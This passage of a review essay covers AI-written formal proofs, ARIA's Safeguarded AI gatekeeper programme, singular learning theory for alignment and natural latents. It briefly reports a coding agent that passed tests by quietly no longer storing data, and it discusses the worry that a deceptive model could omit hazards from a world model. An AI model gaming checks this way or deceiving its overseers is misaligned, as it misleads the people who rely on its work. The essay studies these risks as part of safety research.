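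Proof assistants answer much of this objection, because a machine can check all 200,000 lines of an Isabelle proof and no person has to read them. Forty years later, Lipton's own blog discussed CompCert's record in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), under the heading "Formal Methods as Bugscreen". But De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also argued that the specification of a real system would be as long and changeable as the program. That part of the objection stands, because a proof checker cannot check whether a specification matches what people want.

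Tony Hoare introduced the notation $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$, in a slightly different form, in 1969. He and others expected unverified software to fail disastrously as it grew, but it mostly didn't. In *How Did Software Get Reliable Without Proof?* (1996), he credited careful management, design reviews, testing, generous safety margins, and ideas from formal methods that had spread into ordinary programming.

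The reply is that software can be reliable in ordinary use without being secure, because users seldom meet a rare fault but an attacker searches for it. The unprotected Little Bird was designed for safety rather than security, and in 2013 the hackers could have crashed it or flown it wherever they chose. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI has made the attacker's search so easy that the standard defences no longer suffice. Hoare's observation still applies to software that nobody attacks. The first full Airbus program that Astrée analysed had already run for ten years without a run-time error.

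### What AI has made cheap

Language models often produce convincing nonsense, but *Prediction* (2025) argues that this hardly matters for proofs because the checker rejects invalid ones, as it does any invalid certificate.

Early results on software varied widely by language. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. In Dafny, 82.2% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44.2% in Verus and 26.8% in Lean. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) attributes the gap to automation, since a solver handles many proof steps in Dafny that must be written out in Lean. The benchmark paper attributes Lean's low result mostly to training, which had concentrated on mathematics.

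By autumn 2026 AI models were verifying software that people already use. Anthropic and the company Theorem started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on random inputs to find crashes. They turned each test into a theorem that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points in 123 libraries within a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The theorems assume a simplified machine with no threads or hardware faults.

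In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proved that compiled code from the messaging app Signal provides its main security guarantees, such as protecting past messages if someone later steals a key. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The work took four weeks and found no new vulnerabilities, according to a press report that Schneier (2026) quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists the proof's omissions, including group chats, the phone apps and key generation.

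Comparing line counts exaggerates the gain over seL4, because proofs about machine code are wordy and seL4's 25 person-years included designing and writing the microkernel. Even so, a change from years to weeks is far too large for the counting method to explain. Models can now also find proofs that people had failed to find. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P ≠ NP problem, with versions for Lean, as Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

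### What may stay expensive

Mathematicians had agreed on what VP ≠ VNP means decades before anyone proved it. Software rarely comes with such a statement, and even in mathematics, writing one for a computer is easy to get wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c \text{ and } n\ge 3,\quad a^n+b^n\neq c^n.$$

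Fermat's Last Theorem is false if it is stated in Lean for all natural numbers, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and $0^3+0^3=0^3$. A checker would reject a proof of this false statement, but it cannot detect that a true statement differs from the one intended. Of 290 recent OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code for about 38 did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily have assumed so.

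*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed the tests. A proof would have helped only if the specification had required the database to store data. Lorica also describes lean-zip, a verified compression program whose central theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. That property is essential, but a program that copies the file without compressing it would also satisfy the theorem.

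Anthropic avoided most of this difficulty by choosing a theorem that was easy to state. Everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash, and programmers had already written the fuzz tests. The Signal team had to state much subtler properties and also describe the processor, which took about 26,000 lines that readers have to trust. That is more than three times the length of the C code verified in the original seL4 proof.

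AI can also help with specifications. A human-guided agent wrote the Signal specifications, and the team tested them by putting two old bugs back into the code. The agents then proved that each bug violated a security theorem (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). Anthropic's project used random testing for a similar purpose. Claude wrote a verified interpreter for part of Python, and its results matched those of standard Python on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million random programs. Such tests can expose a bad specification, but they are experiments and can miss cases. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from proof to specification and modelling. They work for a company that sells verification, but the evidence from Signal and Lean supports their conclusion.

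Automating proofs may even make specifications harder to get right. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Engineers can often do without understanding a proof, since a microkernel is just as secure if nobody remembers why a lemma holds. But they do need to understand the specification, and the seL4 team learned about theirs by struggling with the proof, which led to hundreds of changes in the specifications, about half of them to correct design mistakes. If agents do the proving, people will have to find those mistakes in some other way, or get the agents to report them. In the Signal project, the agents flagged about 1% of the code for closer human review.

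## Category theory in engineering and the Safeguarded AI programme

The seL4 team needed years to prove one small microkernel correct. Most engineered systems are far larger, and several suppliers build their parts. Engineers would like to verify each part separately and use the results to determine whether the whole is safe. Category theory studies how things combine, and its advocates hope it can make this possible for systems that involve software, machinery and random events.

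### Joining two components

A hypothetical chemical reactor has a cooling valve. A controller opens the valve by 2 percentage points for every degree the reactor is above its target temperature. Each extra point of cooling pushes the temperature 0.4 degrees below the target one minute later.

A *category* consists of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for joining arrows end to end. Each object also has an arrow that changes nothing. Here the objects are temperature errors and valve adjustments. The controller is an arrow $c$ from errors to adjustments, and the reactor is an arrow $r$ from adjustments to errors. Joining them gives $r\circ c$, which turns the present error into the error a minute later.

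A *functor* translates one category into another and respects the joins. Let $G$ translate each component into the number by which it multiplies its input. Joining components then becomes multiplication:

$$G(r\circ c)=G(r)\times G(c)=-0.4\times 2=-0.8.$$

A reactor that is 1 degree too warm will be 0.8 degrees too cool after a minute, then 0.64 degrees too warm, and so on until it settles. It settles whenever the combined number (here −0.8) lies between −1 and 1, so an engineer can predict the loop's behaviour from one number per component. This is *compositionality*, which means that a property of the whole follows from properties of the parts and the way they connect.

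Many useful properties are not compositional. A controller that opens the valve by 3 points per degree also responds to a small error with a small adjustment, and looks just as harmless when tested alone. But with this controller, the loop multiplies each error by −1.2, so the swings grow.

Control engineers have used rules like this since the 1960s without category theory. The theory might help more when the parts need different kinds of mathematics. *Workshop on Compositional Structures in Systems Engineering and Design* (Breiner, Moeller and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US standards agency NIST, describes a talk by Georgios Bakirtzis on this idea. Engineers draw a system once, as boxes joined by wires, and apply different functors to the same drawing. One functor might give the system's exact behaviour, another its probabilities, and another the contracts each part must satisfy.

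### A theory that almost nobody used

Jared Culbertson wrote a doctoral thesis in pure mathematics and then joined the US Air Force Research Laboratory. *Applying Categorical Thinking to Practical Domains* is his unusually frank review of his attempts to apply category theory there.

One attempt concerned clustering, the sorting of data points into groups of similar items. Mathematicians wanted a method that is functorial, meaning that if someone moves the points closer together, any two that shared a group still share one. In 2008 Gunnar Carlsson and Facundo Mémoli proved that essentially one method of building a hierarchy of groups qualifies. This method, *single linkage*, puts two points in the same group at scale $s$ if a chain of hops, each no longer than $s$, connects them. It qualifies because moving points closer together cannot lengthen any hop. Culbertson and his colleagues extended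 the theory to groups that overlap.

Culbertson sums up the result as "almost no one uses this theory in practice". The theory didn't cover matters that analysts care about, such as uncertainty, outliers, the speed of the algorithms and how to measure distance. There was almost no software, and no convincing example of the theory's value. Analysts rarely worry about functorial consistency, and their existing tools are often good enough for exploring data. Culbertson also admits that mathematical considerations had guided the simplifications.

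Single linkage, the clustering method that category theory singles out, is a poor choice for noisy data because a few outliers can merge separate groups. Suppose the data are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 10, 11, 12. Single linkage keeps the two groups apart until the scale reaches 8. If three stray readings are added at 4, 6 and 8, the groups merge at scale 2.

Culbertson had a similar experience when he and Kirk Sturtz rewrote Bayesian machine learning in categorical terms. The work helped him understand the subject but had little immediate effect on algorithms. He warns that theorems showing that one thing "can be expressed as" another are "not worth much in applications unless accompanied by meaningful machinery". Robinson's argument that every sensor system is a sheaf has the same weakness.

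His later robotics project started from an engineer's problem. Daniel Koditschek, who had worked with Ghrist on the warehouse robots, builds legged machines that open doors and climb stairs by running simple behaviours one after another. He wanted to know when one behaviour can safely hand over to the next. Requiring the end position of one to match the start position of the next can fail, because a controller may bring a robot ever closer to a position without exactly reaching it.

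Culbertson, Koditschek and their colleagues instead allowed small jumps, provided the robot has run for long enough between them. Behaviours described this way can be joined together. The group proved that the resulting systems form a *double category*, which has two kinds of arrow, and released research software. For their problem, they could ignore machines that switch modes infinitely often in a finite time, for example, but they could not use a simplification to smooth motion on surfaces.

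The mathematics had a purpose because it started from a real problem, but it has no outside users yet. Culbertson's slides show robots from Koditschek's engineering papers, but they include no trial in which the categorical theory made a robot safer.

### Tools for systems engineers

About 50 people attended the NIST workshop in November 2022, up from about 20 at the agency's first such meeting in 2017. They included staff from Chevron, LinkedIn and Lockheed Martin. Alan Hylton of NASA presented sheaves as a way to route messages through a future solar-system internet, in which planets and spacecraft keep moving in and out of contact.

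Two software projects were closer to everyday work. The company Conexus uses category theory to merge spreadsheets from different engineers. Each engineer keeps a familiar view of the data, and the software flags any change that breaks another engineer's rule. AlgebraicJulia, an open-source project, lets scientists build large models by joining small ones, and its developers demonstrated it on a model of COVID-19.

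Companies often struggle with inconsistent spreadsheets, so the Conexus tool at least addresses a problem its customers would recognise. But Breiner and colleagues don't say how many people use either product, and attendance at a workshop doesn't show adoption. Participants asked for a shared list of industrial problems, a source of joint funding, and a standard language for exchanging data between engineering tools, which suggests that the field is still looking for users.

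Programming is a clear exception. In the late 1980s, Eugenio Moggi borrowed *monads* from category theory to describe programs that do more than compute a value, such as reading a file. Monads later became part of the programming language Haskell, and programmers with no interest in category theory now use them daily. They help organise code but do not by themselves guarantee that it is safe. In systems engineering, the documented record supports only level 2 of the adoption scale, though Conexus or AlgebraicJulia may have outside users that would justify a higher level.

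### A guarantee with a number in it

The largest current bet on category theory for safety is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Its first director, David Dalrymple, wanted to use AI systems that are too dangerous to release but can still be contained. The contained AI would design a special-purpose system, such as a controller for a power grid, and supply a proof that the design is safe. A *gatekeeper* would release the design only if the proof passed a mechanical check.

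Such a proof needs a specification, a certificate and a *world model*, which describes how the surroundings behave. In an invented example, an AI system orders a drug for a hospital that has 10 boxes in stock.

- **World model.** Under the AI's ordering policy, the stock rises by one box a day with probability 2/3 and falls by one with probability 1/3.
- **Specification.** The chance that the stock ever runs out must be below 0.1%.
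- **Certificate.** The function $V(x)=2^{-x}$, where $x$ is the number of boxes.

To check the certificate, calculate the average value of $V$ one day later:

$$\tfrac23\cdot 2^{-(x+1)}+\tfrac13\cdot 2^{-(x-1)}=2^{-x}\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac23\right)=V(x).$$

So $V$ does not rise on average, which makes it a *supermartingale*. It is also never negative, and it equals 1 when the stock is empty. By a standard theorem, the chance that such a function ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. Here that value is $2^{-10}$, or about 0.098%, so the policy meets the specification. $V$ works like a barrier certificate for a system that involves chance.

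Real specifications would be subtler. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director in spring 2026, suggests limiting how much the AI raises the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

### The case for an abstract language

A model of a power grid may have to represent switches, spinning generators, weather and perhaps a neural network. Engineers already have a modelling language for each, but Ammann argues that choosing any one of them would limit what the Safeguarded AI programme could cover. Her team is trying to build a common language for all of them, based on category theory. Circuits, flow charts and many other engineering notations are all diagrams of objects and connections, so one theory of diagrams might describe how to combine them. The theory teams' main task is to write a dissertation-length definition of this language.

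John Baez, a mathematician outside the programme, suggests another reason in *Safeguarded AI Meeting* (2025). He guesses that software built on general abstract mathematics "is more flexible, yet also easier to formally verify". The guess has some merit, because once someone proves that a certain way of joining models preserves safety, nobody has to prove it again for each new pair of models. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who both lead theory projects in the programme, published a paper in April 2026 on doing this with Lyapunov functions.

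But generality also left temporal type theory with little automation, whereas Astrée succeeded by specialising. Neither Baez nor Ammann cites a comparison in which the abstract approach made verification take less work. Capucci, commenting on Baez's post, makes the more modest and more testable claim that the toolkit mostly combines existing methods and that its novelty is in "doing all of it at once".

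### What the programme has dropped and kept

The programme has changed a great deal since 2024:

| Strand | Original purpose | State by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Define the common language | 22 projects funded, of which at least 7 have closed |
| Platform | Build software to store models, check proofs and help people review them | Continuing, with a wider scope |
| Social questions | Decide whose preferences and risks the specifications should reflect | Continuing |
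| Machine learning | Train AI to use the tools | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications | Build gatekept products for energy, clinical trials and telecoms | Second phase dropped in favour of cybersecurity |

At least nine of the 22 theory projects have category theory terms in their titles. Others are more conventional, such as Mirco Giacobbe's project on supermartingale certificates at the University of Birmingham. ARIA gives no reasons for the seven closures, and some of those grants may have ended on schedule. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) advertised £14.2 million for three to six teams to build the platform.

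The machine-learning strand would have been a single £18 million grant to a non-profit. In November 2025, Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have rejected every applicant, because he now expected general-purpose AI to acquire the necessary skills anyway. A colleague suggested ending the strand at once, he quickly agreed, and the money went to the toolkit instead. His forecast has held up well, since general-purpose models were writing millions of lines of machine-checked proof within a year.

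The applications strand began with nine teams, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). They were to prepare for a larger second phase, which ARIA then dropped. The gatekeeper had made most sense if developers kept their most dangerous AI away from the public. ARIA concluded that this assumption was false, because capable models were becoming openly available. Ammann adds that governments had become less likely to agree on a gatekeeper in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI, starting with secure software.

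In December 2026 ARIA announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call offered each team £2.5 million to £3.5 million. The teams will work in eight-week sprints, and ARIA also sought separate teams to attack the results, as DARPA did with its helicopter.

This redirection makes early results more likely. Programming languages and processors have exact rules, so a team verifying software has much less of the world to model than a team managing a power grid. But it also weakens the programme as a test of category theory. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an article from within ARIA, invites teams to use "whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". A team could succeed with Lean or Isabelle alone, as the seL4 team did, and that would be another success for type theory.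 A common language for unlike parts would matter most for the power grids and supply chains that ARIA has moved away from.

### Results so far

ARIA's programme pages give the £59 million budget but no running total of spending. Individual awards vary widely; the contract lists in ARIA (2025) and ARIA (2026) include £994,424 for Zeroth Research and £186,017 for Timaeus.

The most visible software is CatColab, a website for building models together. The Topos Institute, whose UK branch gets most of its money from ARIA, demonstrated it to about 50 of the programme's researchers in Bristol in August 2025. In December 2026, ARIA still described the wider toolkit as something it was "building and testing".

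Among the application teams, the start-up HASH has the best-documented progress in a real domain. It interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models and began working with industrial partners. Culbertson recommends this kind of contact with practitioners. ARIA does not report that any of these partners is running a certified system, and its thesis, project lists and December page do not name an outside user of the toolkit.

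### When the world model is wrong

The proof about the hospital's stock is only as reliable as the probabilities it assumes, and the certificate can pass its check even when those probabilities are wrong. If the stock rises with probability 0.6 instead of 2/3, the chance of running out is $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%, which is 18 times the certified limit. If rises and falls are equally likely, the stock is certain to run out eventually.

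Ammann's answer is to let models include uncertainty that nobody can reduce to a single probability. Suppose the hospital knows only that the stock rises with probability at least 0.6. The function $(2/3)^x$ is then a valid certificate for every probability in that range, and it guarantees a risk of at most 1.7%, which is a weaker but more believable guarantee. She also proposes monitoring systems in use, so that operators find out when reality differs from the model. Both ideas help when the model's numbers are slightly off, but they help less when the model omits something, such as a recall that empties the shelves in a day.

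The specification also has a fault, because it allows stock to build up and expire. Under the certified policy, the stock grows by an average of one box every three days, or about 120 a year, and much of it may expire. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on specifications and assumptions, so the programme funds tools for reviewing them and research on whose preferences they should reflect. These are sensible things to fund, but so far they are only plans for solving the problem.

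Another worry, raised by a commenter on Baez's post, is that a neural network may be deceptive and that filtering its output is not enough. Baez replied that Dalrymple was designing the box and deliberately assumed little about the AI inside it. This is a good answer for the proof, which a machine checks, but it is less convincing for the world model. Ammann wants AI to help write models and specifications as well, and a deceptive system could leave out an important hazard. She acknowledges that the benefit of AI depends on how aligned it is, and lists as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

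Baez declined to join, partly because the mathematics is so flexible that he cannot control its uses. His work on combining models, which his team uses in epidemiology, helped inspire the theory that Myers is developing for ARIA.

Safeguarded AI is provisionally at level 2 because it has produced theorems and demonstration models. HASH could raise it to level 3 by publishing a trial on a partner's real data. The cybersecurity projects could raise it further if outside companies ship the verified code, but this would count as a success for category theory only where the teams had used it.

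## Learning theory and agent foundations in alignment, judged on the same scale

Safeguarded AI aims to prove guarantees about an AI system without having to understand the system itself. Other mathematically ambitious agendas seek that understanding by studying either what a neural network learns from its training data or how any goal-directed system should reason. Of these, singular learning theory has the most evidence behind it, mainly because researchers can estimate its central quantity on real language models.

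### What the learning coefficient measures

Many different settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data, and they may behave differently on new inputs. Alignment researchers would like to know which of them training will find. The statistician Sumio Watanabe worked out an answer for Bayesian inference, using a theorem about singularities that the algebraic geometer Heisuke Hironaka had proved in 1964. For a large number $n$ of training examples, the *free energy* of a solution is approximately

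$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n,$$

where $L$ is its average loss (error) on the examples. Bayesian inference gives the most probability to the solution with the lowest free energy. The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises complexity, which the *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ measures.

The coefficient $\lambda$ describes how much of the weight space around a solution has nearly the same loss. The volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ decreases. With $n$ examples, Bayesian inference can barely distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than $1/n$. The nearby weights with loss within $1/n$ of the minimum fill a volume of about $n^{-\lambda}$, whose negative logarithm is $\lambda\log n$.

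In a classical, or *regular*, model the data pin down every one of the $d$ parameters, and $\lambda=d/2$. For example, if the loss is $w_1^2+w_2^2$, the weights with loss below $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda=1$. If the loss is $w_1^2w_2^2$, it is zero all along both axes, and the good weights form a cross. On the square where both weights run from −1 to 1, the cross fills a share of

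$$\sqrt{\epsilon}\left(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\right).$$

The exponent of $\epsilon$ is now $1/2$, so $\lambda=1/2$, although the model still has two parameters. At $\epsilon=0.0001$, the cross fills 5.6% of the square and the disc fills 0.008%.

Suppose a network can solve a task by two methods, and the first has a loss 0.001 lower but a $\lambda$ that is 10 higher. With 10,000 examples, the better fit counts for the first method by 10 and the extra complexity counts against it by $10\log 10{,}000\approx 92$, so Bayesian inference gives more weight to the second. Above about 117,000 examples, it gives more weight to the first. An alignment researcher would want to foresee such a switch if one method were honest and the other only looked honest in training.

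However, engineers train networks with gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights, rather than with Bayesian inference. Whether $\lambda$ is very informative about real networks is therefore an empirical question.

Statisticians already use this mathematics. Watanabe derived WAIC, a criterion for comparing models that standard statistical software now calculates. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) mentions another criterion, sBIC, by Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer. In statistics, the mathematics has therefore reached level 4 of the adoption scale, about half a century after Hironaka's theorem. Alignment researchers started using it much more recently.

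### Estimates of λ in language models

The non-profit Timaeus began applying singular learning theory to alignment in 2023. Its founders were unsure whether the theory's quantities could be estimated at a useful scale and whether its predictions would hold for realistic models. To estimate one of these quantities, $\lambda$, researchers randomly sample many weights near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. The estimate is the average rise in loss from the trained weights, suitably scaled. In a 2024 review, Timaeus reported that it had scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters, and that this had resolved its main worries about tractability.

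Nobody knows the true $\lambda$ of a large language model, so researchers have to check their estimates indirectly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues at Timaeus and UK AISI did this using compression in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025). If many nearby weights work equally well, rounding the weights should do little harm. The team tested models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from the Pythia family, whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Models with a higher estimated $\lambda$ were harder to compress, and when compression meant storing each weight in fewer bits, the relationship was close to linear over much of training. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real, but it doesn't show that they predict behaviour.

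It also leaves open whether a simpler measure would do. The obvious candidate is half the number of directions in which the loss rises quadratically. In the example of $w_1^2w_2^2$, this gives the correct answer of 1/2 at every minimum except the origin. At (1, 0), for instance, the loss curves upwards in one direction and is flat in the other. The measure fails at the origin, where the two valleys cross, because the loss has no curvature there in any direction. The singular part of the theory is therefore useful only if trained networks lie at or near such crossings.

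In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made this comparison by studying how Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, learns to close nested brackets. They first identified the parts of the network responsible for this without using any geometry, by removing or altering each of its 144 components, and assigned roles to 26 of them. Erasing the part of the signal that records which brackets are open cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while erasing random parts of the same size hardly changed it.

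The team then compared each component's geometry with its importance, measured by how much removing it changed the predictions. At the end of training, ranking the components by estimated $\lambda$ gave a broadly similar order to ranking them by importance, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On natural text containing brackets, the correlation fell to 0.16, although the team had not identified the working parts for that task.

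Curvature accounted for nearly all of $\lambda$. In a typical measurement that kept the model's predictions nearly unchanged, everything else contributed about 0.03% of the estimate. A basic curvature measure also tracked changes in a component's importance during training far better than $\lambda$ did, with a correlation of 0.97. It records how sharply the predictions respond when the component's output is made slightly stronger or weaker. The high correlation is partly expected, because removing a component amounts to turning its output down to zero.

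Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating $\lambda$. The theory requires the random variations to stay close to the trained model, but under standard settings they move each weight by several times its typical size and change what the model predicts. The study covers one model and one artificial task, so it doesn't refute the approach. The method has been scaled to billions of parameters, but there is still doubt about what its estimates measure.

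### Reweighting the data for a reward model

The most practical result so far uses a related quantity, the *susceptibility*, which estimates how a model would change if one training example counted for more. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) used susceptibilities to map how a model with only 3 million parameters handles different kinds of text, such as numbers and the beginnings of words. *Patterning* (2026) proposed running the calculation backwards, from a desired change in the model to the training examples that should count for more.

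*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) tests this on a *reward model* with 9 billion parameters. Reward models score answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. These models often score long, heavily formatted answers higher than correct ones. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias with pairs of good and bad answers. The longer or more formatted answer is the good one in Easy pairs and the bad one in Hard pairs.

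The team drew many slightly altered copies of the trained reward model. For each copy they recorded the loss $\phi$ on a group of benchmark pairs and the loss $\ell_j$ on each training pair $j$. The susceptibility is

$$\chi_j = -\mathrm{Cov}\left[\phi,\ \ell_j-L\right],$$

where $L$ is the average training loss. If $\phi$ and $\ell_j$ tend to rise and fall together, $\chi_j$ is negative, and giving pair $j$ more weight should reduce the benchmark loss. The team then solved for weights that would lower the loss on Hard pairs and raise it on Easy ones, and retrained the model on the 74,508 reweighted pairs. Where a weight came out negative, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

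They tried a simple target with three groups of benchmark pairs and a finer one with fifteen. The figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs:

| Test | Ordinary training | Three groups | Fifteen groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Easy pairs | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| Easy pairs where the model should favour answering over refusing | 96.3 | 52.2 | 94.6 |
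| RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

The simple target reduced the bias but did not improve the model's overall accuracy, because the model lost about as much on Easy pairs as it gained on Hard ones. It also nearly ruined the model's ability to prefer a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to 2,112 training pairs in which people had chosen a much longer answer over a short refusal. Restoring the normal weights of those pairs removed about two-thirds of the damage. An engineer could use this kind of diagnosis because it identifies the examples responsible.

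The closest alternative, SteerRM, suppresses formatting features inside a finished model. Its best published gain on Hard pairs is 13.2 percentage points, against 14.2 for patterning, though on a different reward model. SteerRM needs no training, whereas patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips to compute the susceptibilities, followed by a full retraining. The same weights also produced gains of 16.0 and 13.6 points on smaller and larger models from the same family, but on a Llama model the gain was only 2.8 points, against 9.2 for SteerRM. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the pairs by answer length alone. This overcorrected, making the model better on Hard pairs than on Easy ones, and lowered its RewardBench 2 score far more than patterning did, so the susceptibilities contain more than a crude preference for short answers.

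The theory justifies the calculation only for small changes in the weights, and these changes were large. Wang and colleagues take the direction of the change from the theory and regard the success of a large step in that direction as an experimental finding. Their main results also omit a comparison with influence functions, an older way to estimate the effect of individual training examples.

Singular learning theory is at level 3 for alignment, because its developers have tested it on real preference data. Independent researchers do use $\lambda$. For example, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to networks that suddenly generalise long after memorising their training data. But that paper studies how networks learn, and neither it nor the study by Ji and colleagues relies on $\lambda$ to make a system safer.

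No laboratory is known to have used the theory in a release or safety decision, although Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has advised Timaeus. In June 2026 staff from Timaeus and UK AISI founded a larger non-profit, Resolution, which now employs Wang, Donoway and Murfet. According to its launch statement, no non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at the frontier. The founders had a reason to make this claim, since they were arguing for a new organisation, but it also applied to their own work. A month later they announced a grant of up to $160 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, whose chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026).

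UK AISI's *Learning Theory* asks whether measurements of $\lambda$ during training can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change. Researchers could test the theory by publishing such predictions in advance and comparing them with predictions from curvature and training loss. If $\lambda$ added nothing to what those measures predict across several models, it would have failed as an alignment tool, though the statistics would still be good.

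### Belief states inside a transformer

Computational mechanics grew out of physics in the 1980s, when James Crutchfield and others studied how much an observer must remember to predict a process. The research group Simplex applies it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Simplex's founders hope to use the structure of the training data to work out what a network must represent internally, so that auditors know what to look for.

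Suppose a machine outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats this cycle endlessly. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point can work out the probability that the machine is at each position in the cycle. These probabilities are the observer's *belief state*.

| Symbols seen so far | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
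| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The symbol after that is certain to be 0 in the last row, but is 1 with probability 3/4 in the row above. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next symbol would lose this difference, so a good predictor has to keep track of the whole belief state.

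A belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state of a process. If there are three hidden states, the probabilities add up to 1, so each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For some processes, these points form a fractal. In 2024 Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol of such a process. They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the correct belief states, and the mapped points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. For a second process, in which many belief states give the same odds for the next symbol, the last layer alone did not reproduce the pattern, but the combined activity of all the layers did.

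The finding is striking because nobody had given the network any information about hidden states. Transformers use a mechanism called attention to combine information from many earlier symbols at once, so the network need not calculate beliefs one symbol after another, as the table does. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes and tests a theory of how attention alters the ideal updates.

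Researchers chose these processes, so they knew the right belief states in advance. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so the same test is hard to repeat on a large language model. The sources searched for this case describe no equivalent test at that scale and no use by a laboratory, though later ones may exist. The programme is at level 2.

The theory could fail in several ways. A larger network might predict a known process well without containing its belief states in any readable form. Or researchers might find the pattern, but altering it might not change the network's predictions, which would mean the network was not using it.

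### Natural latents

Even if auditors could read a model's internal state, the model's concepts might not match theirs. John Wentworth and David Lorell study when one reasoner can translate its concepts into another's. They mainly use information theory, and their main result is in *Natural Latents* (2025).

Imagine two reasoners who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables. A hidden variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

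- **Mediation.** For anyone who knows the variable, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine the variable.

One example is a coin with an unknown bias, tossed 20,000 times, where $X_1$ is the first 10,000 tosses and $X_2$ is the rest. For someone who knows the bias, the first half doesn't help predict the second. Either half also reveals the bias to within about half a percentage point. The bias is therefore very nearly a natural latent. With only ten tosses in each half, the typical error would be about 16 percentage points, and redundancy would fail.

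The theorem says that if the first reasoner's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable the second reasoner uses to mediate between the same two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Mediation means that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once the second reasoner's variable is fixed. The natural latent can be worked out from either one alone, and a quantity that two independent variables each determine must be constant, so the natural latent is fixed too. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee a translation, and that small violations of the conditions cause only small errors.

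Critics point out that people lived for most of history without concepts such as entropy, so even people with the same kind of brain don't automatically arrive at the same concepts. This is a reasonable objection to the broader hope that all capable minds will use similar concepts, but it doesn't contradict the theorem. The theorem applies only to reasoners who already make the same predictions, and people in 1600 could not predict how a steam engine would perform.

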